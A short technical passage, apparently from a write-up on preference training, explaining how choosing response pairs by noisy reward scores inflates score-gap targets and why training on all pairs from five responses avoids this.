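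If b were the same for every prompt, it would act like a lower β, and the developer could correct it by raising β. But b also depends on reliability, which can differ between prompts. At n = 5, b rises from 1.5 to 2.2 when reliability falls from 0.5 to 0.2, so the least reliable scores produce the most exaggerated targets. Shrinking each gap would make the targets correct on average, but only if the developer knew the reliability for each prompt.

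Training a model to match the score gaps of all ten pairs from five responses avoids the inflation without an estimate of reliability, because no pairs are selected by score. A quarter of these pairs have the wrong label, which makes them a poor choice for ordinary DPO, but a wrong label with a small gap does little harm when the loss uses the size of the gap. A developer who wants to use score size therefore has a good reason to keep the middle responses. The trained model would still learn any preference for length in the scores.
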